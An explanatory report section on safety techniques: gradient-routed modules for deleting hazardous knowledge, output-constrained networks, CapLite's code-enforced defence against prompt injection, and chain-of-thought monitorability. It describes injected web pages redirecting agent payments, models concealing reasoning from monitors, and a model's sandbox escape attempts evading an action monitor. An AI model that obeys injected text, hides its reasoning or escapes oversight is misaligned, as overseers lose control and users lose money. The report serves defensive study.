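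The method can also affect unlabelled data, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a language model, they restricted the learning signal for the word "California" to one number in the vectors of several layers. After training, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that number.

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to knowledge that can help people either cure a disease or create one. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules beside the feed-forward network in every layer. In the main experiment there were four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Everything else, including attention and embeddings, belongs to the core. A mixture-of-experts model learns its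 own routing, but in GRAM the labels on the training text decide which modules run and which weights change:

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that runs |
| A restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability $p$ |
| Unlabelled (one experiment only) | The core and all modules | All of them |

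To remove virology, a developer deletes the virology module from every layer. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four modules gives $2^4=16$ possible combinations of subjects. With the alternative, data filtering, the developer trains a separate model for each combination and leaves the unwanted text out of its training data.

Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much of a subject remains in a model. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 77% of its training. The table shows the ratios for small models trained on children's stories, where 4 of 48 topics stood in for restricted subjects. The last column shows the ratios for the removed topics after an attacker trains the model on 128 short samples from each. MaxEnt is a method meant to make a finished model forget a subject.

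| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio after deletion is 0.77, and models that never saw the removed topics score 0.78, so by this measure deleting a module removes about as much as leaving the text out of training. Both ratios are high because predicting a story about aliens takes mostly ordinary English. The attack almost completely reversed MaxEnt, whereas GRAM resisted it about as well as data filtering did.

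### What happens when updates reach the core

The probability $p$ determines how often restricted text may change the core. In another experiment on the stories, Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1:

| $p$ | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting every update reach the core made the model better at everything, including the topics it was supposed to lose. Blocking all updates removed those topics most cleanly but produced the weakest model. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

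At those values GRAM is a soft constraint. In the main experiment $p$ was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also updated the core, and nothing in the design prevents the core from learning virology from them. The evidence that it mostly doesn't comes from experiments, in which GRAM closely matched data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Even $p=0$ doesn't isolate the core completely, because general text sometimes runs through the virology module, and the core's updates then depend on what that module has learned.

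Restricted knowledge can also enter the core when labels are missing. When the team removed half of the labels, data filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects, because it treated unlabelled virology text as general text. GRAM left a ratio of only 0.60. Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption drew the unlabelled text into the right modules, but have not tested this directly.

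Implementation errors can also undermine the separation. Training programs often add up the gradients of several small batches before updating any weights. If the batches concern different subjects, a simple program mixes their gradients, and a module learns from text that should not have reached it. Roland and colleagues wrote a procedure to keep the gradients apart.

Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiments also measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a dangerous task. In the main experiment the attacker had about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could teach part of a subject even to models that had never seen it. When useful and dangerous knowledge overlap heavily, as with vaccines and biological weapons,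 separating them cleanly may be impossible with any method.

### Outputs confined to a safe region

A network's last step can make certain outputs impossible. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe a design called ConstraintNet, which receives a permitted region along with its ordinary input. If the region has corners $v_1,\dots,v_M$, the network produces one score $z_i$ for each corner, and a final layer without learned weights computes

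$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i\,v_i$$

The softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the region's corners. If the region is convex, the output therefore lies inside it for any weights and any input.

The safety example is a controller that keeps a car at a suitable distance from the vehicle ahead. It outputs an acceleration, and the region is the interval from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$. Suppose these limits are −3 and 1 m/s². Scores of 0 and 2 for the two limits become weights of 12% and 88%, so the car accelerates at $0.12\times(-3)+0.88\times 1\approx 0.5$ m/s². No scores could make it accelerate at more than 1 m/s².

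The guarantee covers the interval, but whether the car avoids a collision depends on how $a_{\max}$ is calculated. Brosowsky and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead keeps its current acceleration, and they set $a_{\max}$ to the largest value that still lets the car brake in time, within limits on how hard and how abruptly it may brake. They report no test results for the controller.

Suppose two vehicles travel 30 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and the rear car's controller may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. The calculation shows no danger while both keep a steady speed. If the vehicle ahead then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after $20^2/(2\times 8)=25$ metres, while the car behind needs $20^2/(2\times 3.5)\approx 57$ metres, even if it reacts at once. A safe stop would require a gap of at least 32 metres, so the cars collide even though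 every output stayed inside its interval. A designer could avoid this by assuming that the vehicle ahead may brake hard at any moment, but the car would then have to keep a larger distance.

A wrong region can also force a wrong answer. Brosowsky and colleagues use the same method to locate facial features, with a rule that the eyes must be above the nose. They point out that a rotated picture can violate this rule, and the network then cannot give the right positions.

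### Rules enforced outside the model

Developers can also leave the network alone and restrict what its outputs can do. Watanabe recommends this for rules that a program can check exactly, such as "no outgoing network connections", and would leave matters of judgement, such as avoiding deception, to training. CapLite, the system that Xu and colleagues built, protects agents from prompt injection in this way:

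1. The model reads only the user's request and lists the actions that would change something, such as sending an email or making a payment. It can't add to this list later.
2. The agent looks up information with tools that can only read.
3. Before each action, ordinary code checks that the recipient, amount, account or destination appears in the user's request. If it doesn't, the code refuses the action or asks the user to confirm.

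If a web page tells the agent to send money to another account, CapLite's code blocks the transfer even if the model attempts it. In tests with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, attackers succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 attempts against unprotected agents and in none against agents using CapLite.

This protection made the agents much less useful. Without any attack, they completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks with CapLite and 59.4% without it. In 43% of the failures, the model's initial list lacked an action that the task required, so a model that planned better might complete more tasks. The rule itself causes other failures, because the agent has to stop and ask when a user describes a recipient without naming them. No one answered these questions in the tests, and they accounted for 8% to 12% of the failures.

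Under the rule, a malicious page can't change who receives an email, but it can influence what the email says, because the model still writes the text. The page can also affect dates and the agent's final answer to the user.

Someone also has to write the rules that the code enforces. In Progent, an earlier system, the agent's own model writes them. Progent completed more ordinary tasks (43.8%) but let 676 attacks through. Among Qwen3 models, the success rate of attacks on Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models were easier to manipulate and did not write correspondingly better rules.

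### The bound on unwritten reasoning and what models do within it

A model's architecture limits its opaque serial depth, and many people hoped that this limit would force models to write down any long plan. In December 2026, researchers at AISI reported that models can do more and more without writing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

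In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. They conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

None of this contradicts the bound, which limits how many dependent steps a model can take between two readable tokens but doesn't determine how many it actually takes. Suppose two models share a bound of 10,000 steps and a problem requires 3,000. The weaker model may have learned to link only 500 steps reliably in a row, so it has to write out its working. A better-trained model can solve the problem without doing so and still be far below the bound. OpenAI has said that the depth of its current models is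 within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better use of the available depth.

The minutes a person spends on a problem don't measure how many dependent steps it requires. A student may spend half an hour trying one approach after another, while a model can examine several at the same time. A model can also replace a long derivation with a theorem it remembers.

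The bound is still useful for comparing designs, and it gives developers a reason to avoid latent reasoning and unreadable memories. It is much weaker as an assurance about a particular model. Developers can't conclude that a harmful plan must appear in the text unless they know that every way of working it out takes more steps than the bound allows. The proven limits concern artificial tasks with inputs that grow without end. Earlier models wrote out their working on many problems that they had enough depth to solve silently, so some of the openness that people attributed to the architecture existed because those models had not yet learned to do so.

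Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen this ability. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The bound does not protect against this, because it counts every written token as readable even if the text omits what matters.

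Developers can monitor a model's actions as well as its reasoning, but AISI found that monitoring actions is also becoming harder. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.
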